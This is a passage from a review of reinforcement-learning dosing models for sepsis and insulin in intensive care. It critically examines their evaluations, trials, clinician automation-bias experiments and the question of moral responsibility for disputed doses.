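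| Highest dose of fluid, with blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% | Less often |

This test avoids the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation, because checking whether a recommendation is on the list requires only the recommendation and the patient's readings.

Across all four hazards, clinicians gave a dangerous dose at 21,489 decision points, about 2.2% of the total. The model recommended a dangerous dose at 20,079, about 6.6% fewer. The significance tests treat every decision as independent, but one patient contributes many decisions in a row, so the tests make the differences look more certain than they are.

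Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, which had depended only on survival. They added a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each dose that met one of the four conditions, and retrained the model. The number of dangerous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure and about 6% below the original model's. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because it left fewer patients with untreated low blood pressure.

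That is a modest improvement, since the retrained model still made almost 19,000 recommendations for doses that its own developers had listed as dangerous. A penalty lowers a dose's score without forbidding the dose, so the model will still recommend it if the predicted later reward outweighs the penalty. Grouping patients into states may also be to blame, if the retrained model kept that design. A state can include one patient with a blood pressure of 53 and another with 57, and both get the same recommendation. A simple filter on the model's output that blocked any dose meeting one of the four conditions would have removed all the dangerous recommendations.

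The team reported that making the model safer reduced its performance only slightly. Off-policy evaluation estimated a value of 90 for the retrained model, 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. I would not rely on these numbers.

On the 2018 scale of minus 100 to plus 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is even harder to believe than the earlier 84.5. Festor and colleagues point out that one would expect some drop in the retrained model's value because it also includes the new penalties.

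The clinicians' rates are hard to interpret too. Festor and colleagues describe the listed decisions as "'obviously' dangerous", yet clinicians left a blood pressure below 55 untreated more than half the time. Those patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their clinicians may have chosen to tolerate a low reading in someone otherwise fairly well. Some were probably dying patients whom the exclusion rules had missed. Clinicians may also raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain haemorrhages. The study counts all such decisions as errors, so its results do not show that the model is safer than a clinician.

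The test shows how often the model gives advice that a clinician ought to question, which is worth knowing regardless of what clinicians do themselves. But its list of hazards is short. For example, it leaves out giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure, which Festor and colleagues say a finished system should cover. The test would also miss a vasopressor dose that is somewhat too high for the patient, unless it was the highest dose and the patient's blood pressure was already above 95.

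### Shadow mode and the bedside

Old records from Boston cannot show how the model would behave in a London hospital. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* was designed to test the model at two NHS trusts and received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The model would run in shadow mode, processing real patients' data without showing its output to the staff treating them. Off-duty intensive care doctors would assess its recommendations.

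Imperial College London's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a recruitment target of 15. Each doctor states a dose, sees the model's dose, and then states a dose again. The difference between the doctor's two doses measures the model's influence. The doctor also rates the model's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

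The investigators also planned to record missing data, delays and crashes. These matter because a model trained on tidy records may be used on a ward where the latest lactate result has not arrived. Live data also lacks the early laboratory results that were in the model's training records. In shadow mode, the team can see how this affects the model's doses without risk to anyone. The developer cannot run this test alone because it needs the hospital's patients and computer systems.

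In the next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the model would run in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units across the same two trusts, with a planned 64 participants. Doctors would record whether the recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The last question is useful because it separates doses a doctor would merely have set differently from doses the doctor considers unsafe.

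Neither study's results appear to have been published. Imperial College London last updated the XP2 entry in February 2023, when it expected the study to finish that June, and the study's status is now listed as unknown. In the entry, the investigators write that XP1 enabled them to check the algorithm's safety in British patients, but they do not give the findings.

Even good results would have left the main question open, because neither study had a comparison group. The investigators described XP2 as preparation for a large randomized trial. Agreement with doctors is also an awkward measure of success for a model meant to improve on their decisions, because when doctors rate a dose as too high, either they or the model may be wrong.

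The case for running XP1 rested partly on weak evidence. In the registry entry, the investigators estimate that the model could achieve a 10% relative reduction in deaths, or more than 1,000 fewer a year in the United Kingdom. They also cite the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the model's, a pattern that Gottesman and colleagues had reproduced with random treatment.

### When to start vasopressin

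A more recent model deals with a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Patients usually receive norepinephrine first, and clinicians may then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor, but guidelines give little help on when to do so. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule. Every hour, the model chose whether to start vasopressin. The team developed the rule with data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

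In the outside hospitals, the model would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would have recommended starting earlier, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions agreed with the model's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

All of this comes from past records, in which the treating clinicians made every decision without seeing a recommendation. The result therefore does not establish that patients would survive more often if clinicians followed the model.

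The analysis is still much stronger than the AI Clinician's plot. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the patient's changing condition and ran checks that should find no effect, such as whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result away. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

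$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Calculating the E-value starts with inverting a ratio below 1. Because death was common in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The inverted risk ratio is therefore $1/\sqrt{0.81}\approx 1.11$, which gives an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of agreement with the rule and the chance of survival by about half could account for the whole association. For the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, the E-value is only about 1.27.

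Prompt antibiotics are a plausible explanation, because a team that is quick to add vasopressin may also be quick with antibiotics. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC'S of AI* that the data lacked information on antibiotics and on control of the source of infection. They also point to randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together suggest a much smaller effect on mortality, if any (risk ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). They add that better timing might still produce a benefit that those trials missed.

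The reward raises a separate doubt because it can score a death the same as a recovery. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care clinicians, explains that the model gained one point for each hour of survival and lost 20 for a death, with smaller rewards for improvements such as falling lactate. Leaving those smaller rewards aside, the model gets 24 points for a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours, the same as for one who dies there after 44 hours (44 minus 20). The scores match because the hourly points stop at recovery as well as at death, but no patient would regard the outcomes as equal. The review also reports that when the researchers gave the components of the reward equal weight, the model no longer found a policy that scored better than the clinicians.

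A randomized trial is now testing whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but it does not test the model. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between a low and a high threshold for adding vasopressin. The main outcome is death within 28 days. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, the trial has 2,050 participants, and the researchers planned to complete the main data collection in July 2026. A benefit from the low threshold would make the model's advice more credible, but hospitals might not need a model if a fixed threshold works.

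### Insulin doses that doctors confirmed

Models for insulin dosing have advanced further than those for sepsis dosing, partly because they are easier to test. Staff measure a patient's blood glucose several times a day, so the effect of a poor dose usually shows within hours and the doctor can adjust the next one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other learns which doses to give by trial and error on these predicted responses, while a second training signal keeps its doses close to those doctors give. The predictions were rough, missing the measured glucose of patients from another hospital by 2.28 mmol/L on average, when the target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide.

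In 40 past cases, the system's doses were closer to an expert panel's than junior and intermediate doctors' doses were, but not as close as senior doctors' doses. In another 45 cases, experts who did not know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Specialists then assessed the system's recommendations for 20 current patients at the bedside.

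The last step was a trial in 16 patients over five days. Doctors made the final dosing decisions and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

The trial had no comparison group, and the patients' glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, because they were in hospital to get it under control. Sixteen patients are also far too few to rule out serious harm, since a complication that affects 17% of patients would have about a 5% chance of affecting none of them. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the trial tested the system and the doctors together. The system would have done worse alone if the rejected doses were the dangerous ones.

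In a later randomized trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals either to an AI system or to senior specialists with more than ten years' experience. Doctors reviewed and confirmed the AI system's doses each morning. The system is probably a successor to Wang's, since the teams overlap and Ying and colleagues refer to an earlier proof-of-concept trial.

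Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the specialists' group. The trial aimed to show that the system was no more than 6 percentage points worse than the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the system's favour, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the trial met its aim but did not show that the system was better.

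Random assignment avoids the confounding that undermines the sepsis studies, because the severity of a patient's illness cannot influence which group the patient joins. The result covers only five days of glucose control, in patients without severe heart, liver or kidney disease. It does not show that complications of diabetes or deaths fell, or how much the doctors' review protected patients. The doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, which could mean that nearly all the doses were good or that the doctors did not check them carefully. The researchers would have had to include some bad doses to find out which explanation was right.

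If the system uses reinforcement learning, this may be the only randomized trial of such dosing published in 2025 or 2026. No comparable trial seems to exist for sepsis. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomized trials up to November 2025, five of which tested AI. Two of the ten reported fewer deaths, but they tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system. Both alert staff to patients at risk and leave the staff to choose the treatment.

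### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

These tests can be done without knowing how a model arrives at a dose, but many clinicians and researchers want to know that too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, for example, lists a rationale for each recommendation and prospective safety tests among the conditions for bedside use.

The philosopher Alex John London has made the strongest objection to such demands for explanation. Doctors often use treatments whose mechanism is unknown, provided they have been shown to work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for some 70 years before researchers discovered how it works. If patients do better with an opaque model, withholding it until someone can explain it would harm them. A convincing explanation also doesn't prove benefit, since many treatments with a plausible mechanism have failed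 in trials.

In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues explained their model by calculating how much each variable contributed to its decisions. According to The Bottom Line, the most important variables were time since the onset of shock, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. These variables make medical sense but, as with the AI Clinician, that does not rule out confounding, in this case by prompt antibiotics.

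However, London's argument supports using opaque models only where there is good evidence of outcomes, which most dosing models lack. Neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin model has shown a benefit in a trial. Comparing them to aspirin doesn't justify their use, because the comparison assumes they have evidence of benefit. The insulin system comes closest to meeting his condition, but only for short-term glucose control in patients like those in the trial. For that use, a hospital could reasonably accept doses that nobody can fully explain.

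The comparison with drugs is also limited, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas retraining a model or connecting it to different records can change the doses it recommends. A trial result applies to the version tested, so a hospital needs some way to check that its own version still behaves the same way.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a model gives better advice on average but occasionally gives poor advice, without explaining either. The clinician has to distinguish a harmful dose from one that is unfamiliar but better, and a trial's average result does not help with that. London could reply that if clinicians in the trial were free to reject the advice, the result already includes their mistakes. That is a good reply on whether to install the system, but the clinician still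 has little to tell a family who ask why their relative received a particular dose.

The tests reveal different faults, and passing one is no guarantee of passing another:

| Test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation on past records | Policies that score badly even on the available data; estimates that rest on very few patients | Effects of facts that nobody recorded; a reward that does not match what patients want |
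| Changing the reward or other settings and retraining, as in OVISS | Results that depend on an arbitrary design choice | Errors that every version shares |
| Counting listed hazards, as Festor and colleagues did | Doses that experts already consider dangerous | Hazards missing from the list; harmful doses that look ordinary |
| Blinded expert review, as Wang and colleagues used | Doses that specialists would reject | Mistakes that specialists also make |
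| Shadow mode, as planned for XP1 | Missing or late data, crashes, and odd recommendations for current patients | Effects on clinicians' decisions at the bedside and on patients' health |
| Bedside use without a comparison group, as planned for XP2 and in the 16-patient insulin trial | Practical problems, frequent rejection of the advice, and common, obvious harm | Whether patients do better or worse than under ordinary care; rare harm |
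| Randomized trial, as run by Ying and colleagues | Worse average results than ordinary care on the outcomes measured | Rare harm; harm to kinds of patients left out of the trial; whether clinicians would catch a bad dose |

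## Experiments in which clinicians received safe and unsafe dosing advice

Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether intensive care doctors would notice dangerous dosing recommendations for sepsis, something the insulin trials did not test. They showed the doctors made-up doses, some of them dangerous, and asked which ones they would stop. The doctors said they would stop about five in six of the dangerous doses.

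Concern about automation bias motivates these experiments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who rely too heavily on automation overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. A clinician who gives a bad dose that the system recommended might have chosen the same dose anyway, so researchers need to know what clinicians do without the advice to detect the bias.

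### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients presented on a computer screen. Each doctor saw some of 24 patient scenarios taken from the Boston records. The screen showed the patient's chart, either alone or with what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose and a short explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could compare doses given with and without advice.

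When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid doses differed from those chosen without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour, and their vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. In the study, a vasopressor dose above 0.5 counted as large, so the shift was about a tenth of that threshold. Adding an explanation made no real difference (85 ml and 0.05). The shifts were somewhat smaller, and not statistically significant, when doctors saw information about other doctors' doses.

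These figures measure distance in either direction, so they show that doctors responded to the advice but not how far they moved towards it. Part of each figure is also due to chance, because two groups of doctors would give slightly different doses even without advice. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and years of experience did little to predict how closely they kept to the recommended dose.

Nagendran and colleagues did not label any dose as wrong, so their experiment can show how much advice influenced clinicians but not how many errors they made. Decision aids are meant to influence clinicians, and this is a problem only if bad advice influences them as much as good advice does.

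### Dangerous doses at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the more direct test. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each made a ward round of six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite, with a mannequin in the bed, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and stated doses for the next hour, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and stated doses again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically.

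The researchers made up all the recommendations. Each doctor got four safe ones and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, one was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure also includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would most likely have refused it.

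The assumption is optimistic, because doctors wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they had seen any recommendation, so some of the requests probably had more to do with a difficult patient than with the recommended dose. The senior doctors in the experiment also did not stop significantly more of the unsafe doses than the junior ones. Still, requests rose to 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice, and junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. On a ward where help comes quickly, senior doctors would catch some of the missed doses this way.

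A doctor can also refuse a dose and still be swayed by it. The researchers measured the influence of a recommendation as

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for a doctor who adopts it. Suppose a doctor means to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The influence is only 0.2, and this doctor might well have stopped a machine from giving 0.50. But the patient gets 80% more of the drug than the doctor first intended.

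Unsafe advice seems to have affected the doses doctors chose. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of safe advice, but because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors wanted to give, they moved vasopressor doses more in absolute terms (by 0.08 on average, against 0.01 after safe advice). Counting only the recommendations that doctors would have stopped misses this effect. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is some reassurance.

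In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had meant to stop the unsafe dose but now let it through. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often colleagues have this effect, and the nurse was following a script that favored the AI's advice. A real nurse might equally object to a dangerous dose. Intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drug within a reasonable range, so nurses are used to judging doses, perhaps more than the doctors in the experiment were.

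Several features of the experiment probably made the doctors more watchful than they would be at work. They knew that researchers were observing them, and they had learned in the briefing that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure and no other patients to see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that findings conflict on whether time pressure worsens the bias, so doctors on a busy ward would not necessarily miss more unsafe doses. In real care, unlike in the simulation, a clinician who sees a patient's blood pressure climb can also correct the dose within minutes.

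There is no agreed correct dose in sepsis, so for the unsafe advice the team chose doses so extreme that most specialists would reject them. In a pilot, specialists agreed with 93% of the labels. Because the doses were extreme, the result applies only to gross errors. The team wanted a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, since doctors presumably miss more errors when the dose is only somewhat too high.

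### Where doctors looked, and whether explanations helped

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and the results from these appear in a separate paper, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Its 19 participants were among the 38 doctors in the 2025 paper, so it is not a second experiment that confirms the first. The two papers give the same ethics approval number and refer to each other as companions. The 2025 paper reports usable data from the glasses for 19 doctors, 13 of them men, which matches the 2024 paper's sample.

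Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe. Their eyes came to rest on it 962 times on average in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommended dose itself. Doctors did not look significantly more at the four explanations, and they did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. It seems that they recognized a strange dose on sight and did not investigate further, an approach that may miss unsafe doses that look normal.

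The experiment was a poor test of whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, though it is often taken as evidence that they do not. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly reveal what had produced an unsafe dose. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this, and that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. They found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how much they looked at them. Surveys in which clinicians say they want explanations are therefore weak evidence that clinicians would use them.

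Other experiments provide little more evidence that explanations help. In the 2023 study with 24 scenarios, the explanation listed the five features that best matched the patient to the model's chosen state. Some doctors commented that these features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations. In another experiment, with participants who were not clinicians, an explanation made the advice more influential, and a bad explanation did so about as much as a good one.

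That last result is the most worrying because it suggests that some people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without assessing its content. Nobody has yet shown that explanations help clinicians detect unsafe doses. An explanation that listed the information the model lacked might do better than the kinds tested.

### Taking part of the advice

Clinicians usually make finer choices than whether to stop or accept a dose. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer Boston data and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, selected so that the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI, then received recommendations for the other three.

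Seven clinicians ignored the recommendations. Twelve did what the researchers called negotiating. They might accept the vasopressor and refuse the fluid, change the amount, or agree to a drug but delay it by an hour or two. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two accepted at least part of every one. Overall, clinicians made the same choice as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they did not. With 24 decisions in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

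Explanations raised clinicians' confidence and their ratings of the AI, but not their agreement with it. Clinicians always saw the explanations later in the session than the plain recommendations, so growing familiarity may account for some of the better ratings.

In the transcripts, eight clinicians expected the model's advice to match the guidelines, which call for fluid first and vasopressors if the blood pressure does not recover, and became sceptical when it did not. One described a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours as "like sprinkling water on her." Eleven wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help.

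Comparing a recommendation with the guidelines is a weaker check than examining the patient at the bedside, because it counts against any unfamiliar treatment, good or bad. This may partly explain why doctors in the simulation stopped 29% of the safe doses.

A much larger experiment by some of the same researchers tested how this selective use of advice affects the quality of decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. They used a different model, which finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Its recommendations can therefore be confounded by how severely ill those patients were. Five experienced specialists, who had not seen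 the model's output, rated every possible treatment for each case, and the researchers counted the treatments with the top score as optimal.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one case without AI.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
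|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without AI. The single recommendations were usually not the best treatment, but physicians who saw them made far better choices than the ones recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues attributed this to physicians who adjusted the advice. When a recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring option, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan, were much more likely to reach an optimal treatment than those who departed further from it. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient.

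The same data contain signs of automation bias. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Among physicians who saw options to avoid, the share who chose a good treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the model wrongly warned against it.

This is the best evidence that clinicians can improve on bad dosing advice, but it concerns the quality of treatment choices more than their danger. In every case, at least three treatments were rated somewhat likely to help, so a physician could miss the optimal treatment and still choose a reasonable one. The ratings are also opinions, and no patient received any of these treatments.

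### Wrong advice in diagnosis

Researchers have studied diagnostic AI more, where they know which advice is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. A model estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

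On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions, a net loss of about one in five right decisions. The drop was 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 10 among physicians. However, the cases without AI always came first, so the comparison was not randomized, and tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

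The randomized part of the study compared clinicians who saw the wrong predictions with clinicians who instead saw a message that the system deferred to them. Withholding the predictions only partly restored accuracy, to 55%. Clinicians who saw the message also failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

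AI training does not appear to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six invented cases. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group, and that group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the other group received from correct suggestions.

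Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

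These results from diagnostic studies do not transfer directly to dosing, because a clinician who partly trusts a recommended dose can move part of the way towards it, whereas one who accepts a wrong diagnosis adopts the whole error. However, the errors in the diagnostic studies were plausible, unlike the extreme doses in the simulation suite. The diagnostic studies may therefore be the better guide to what happens when a dosing model gives wrong advice that looks reasonable, and they suggest a much higher rate of error than the simulation does.

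### How much unsafe advice gets through

In a single experiment with 38 doctors in one simulation suite, the doctors missed about 17% of extreme doses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 25%, and it is probably somewhat too narrow because each doctor contributed two decisions. If every request for a second opinion had brought someone who refused the dose, the figure would be 8%. There is no figure for doses that are harmful but within the usual range, since researchers would first need to know which doses those are.

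Festor and colleagues found that the AI Clinician recommended a dose they had listed as dangerous at about 2% of decision points. If doctors on a ward behaved like those in the simulation, then of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 284 of the 980 others, so only about one stop in 18 would concern a dangerous dose. Stopping a safe dose usually does little harm, because the patient gets the dose the doctor would have given anyway, but it removes any benefit the model offers. Doctors who learn that most of their objections were unnecessary may also start to object less.

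Dangerous doses may reach patients more often than the 3 times in 1,000 obtained by multiplying the two rates, because clinicians may be worse at catching errors in the cases where the model makes them. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their 2026 model on past records, it scored better than the clinicians overall, but its advantage disappeared among patients who had many abnormal signs or for whom very different treatments seemed reasonable. The physicians in their experiment also struggled with such cases. In the 2023 think-aloud study, the clinicians who accepted the advice in full did so mainly when they were unsure of their own judgement. Clinicians therefore seem likely to rely on the model most in the cases where it is least reliable.

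Clinicians are still a worthwhile safeguard against gross errors, and developers and hospitals should not remove them because of these results. A software filter would stop extreme doses more dependably, but it would need careful design because clinicians in Jabbour's study undertreated patients when the system withheld its prediction. No experiment gives developers or hospitals grounds to assume that clinicians will catch less obvious errors.

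## One disputed dose: who is morally responsible when the clinician follows or overrides

A clinician who misses a harmful but ordinary-looking dose does not automatically deserve blame. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) applied the two usual conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control, to the AI Clinician. They concluded that nobody involved with it robustly meets these conditions.

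Losing control through recklessness does not excuse people, and neither does being ignorant through negligence. The point about ignorance matters a great deal here, because everyone involved in a model's recommendation is ignorant of something.

In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra describes a doctor who fails to cure a patient because the doctor does not know the treatment. The doctor is not to blame if nobody has discovered the treatment yet, but is to blame if it came up at medical school and the doctor paid no attention. Philosophers call this earlier lapse a benighting act, and they generally agree that people are to blame for harm they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for such a lapse.

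They disagree about what makes the lapse itself blameworthy. On a strict view, the student must have known that it was wrong not to listen, or be to blame for not knowing, which requires an earlier lapse that meets the same test. Hardly anyone would then be blameworthy for anything done in ignorance. Mishra leans towards asking whether the doctor could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and suggests lighter blame where finding out would have taken skills outside the doctor's training. That test suits dosing models, because one can expect a clinician to read a chart but not to audit a reward function.

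### One patient, four versions

Suppose a patient in septic shock is already on a vasopressor. The clinician plans to give 0.15 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for the next four hours, and the AI system recommends 0.30. Neither dose would look strange to an intensive care doctor.

Assume that the higher dose is better for most patients with these readings because it gets more blood to the organs. In a few of them, however, the infection has weakened the heart, and the higher dose harms them because the heart has to pump against narrower vessels. An ultrasound scan would show the weakness, but the model's data contain no scan results, so it recommends 0.30 for every patient with these readings.

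| | Sound heart: 0.30 is better | Weak heart: 0.15 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the advice | The patient does well | Too much of the drug harms the patient |
| Clinician overrides the advice | Too little of the drug harms the patient | The patient does well |

When the clinician follows good advice and the patient recovers, nobody asks how the dose was chosen. The clinician may have examined the patient, looked for a scan and decided that the higher dose made sense, or may have accepted the recommendation without checking it. The clinician deserves credit only in the first case. Likewise, the developer and the hospital deserve credit only if they tested the model thoroughly.

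The clinician who follows bad advice may have behaved exactly the same way. If nobody had scanned the heart and nothing suggested a need to, the clinician controlled the dose but, through no negligence, did not know the one fact that made it dangerous. The clinician is more blameworthy if the notes contained a scan from that morning. Even then, the clinician might have assumed the recommendation already reflected the scan, a reasonable mistake if nobody had explained what the model leaves out.

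The developer chose the model's variables, so it knew what the model left out. It did not know this patient, but it could foresee that some patients among thousands would have weak hearts. The hospital decided whether to use the model on the ward, and it could have asked for a list of the missing information and put a warning on the screen. Both had less control over this dose than the clinician did, but far more control over how often such doses would come up.

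A clinician who overrides good advice has the most control, because they chose the harmful dose themselves. But it is hard to fault them for a dose that many colleagues would have given, unless they had good evidence that the model's doses were better. If the developer had such evidence and the hospital never passed it on, the hospital shares the blame for the override.

When the clinician overrides bad advice, the patient does well. The clinician deserves credit if they overrode it because of the scan, but not if they reject everything the computer recommends. The developer and the hospital have still put a faulty model on the ward, and they were just as careless as if the patient had died. Since no harm occurred, nobody is likely to investigate unless the clinician reports the override.

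The result is therefore a poor guide to blame. Whether the patient has a weak heart may be pure luck from the clinician's point of view, so the same conduct can end well for one patient and badly for another. After a death, the family or a hospital inquiry has to ask what each person could have known beforehand.

### How the AI Clinician weakens knowledge and control

Habli and colleagues accept that the clinician makes the final choice and meets both conditions for that choice, but they consider this account incomplete. The model has already interpreted the data, and the clinician can neither change how it does so nor find out exactly how it arrived at a dose. Workload and a habit of relying on the machine also affect the clinician's choice.

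They give examples of how the AI Clinician's advice can differ from what a clinician wants. Electronic records don't capture the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath, so the model might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. It may also accept a wildly abnormal blood result that a clinician may disregard as a laboratory error. Because the model uses only the patient's current state, it could recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that clinicians would normally avoid.

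Specialists also disagree on the best treatment for sepsis, so neither the clinician nor the developer has a settled standard for judging the model's dose.

Habli and colleagues conclude that calling the system advisory does not secure the clinician's accountability. Clinicians who take the time to form their own opinion gain little from the model, and those who blindly accept its advice have even less knowledge and control than before.

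The argument is much stronger for the patient with the weak heart and no scan, where nothing at the bedside reveals the error, than for the patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid. In the second case, the clinician has all the knowledge and control needed to refuse to give more.

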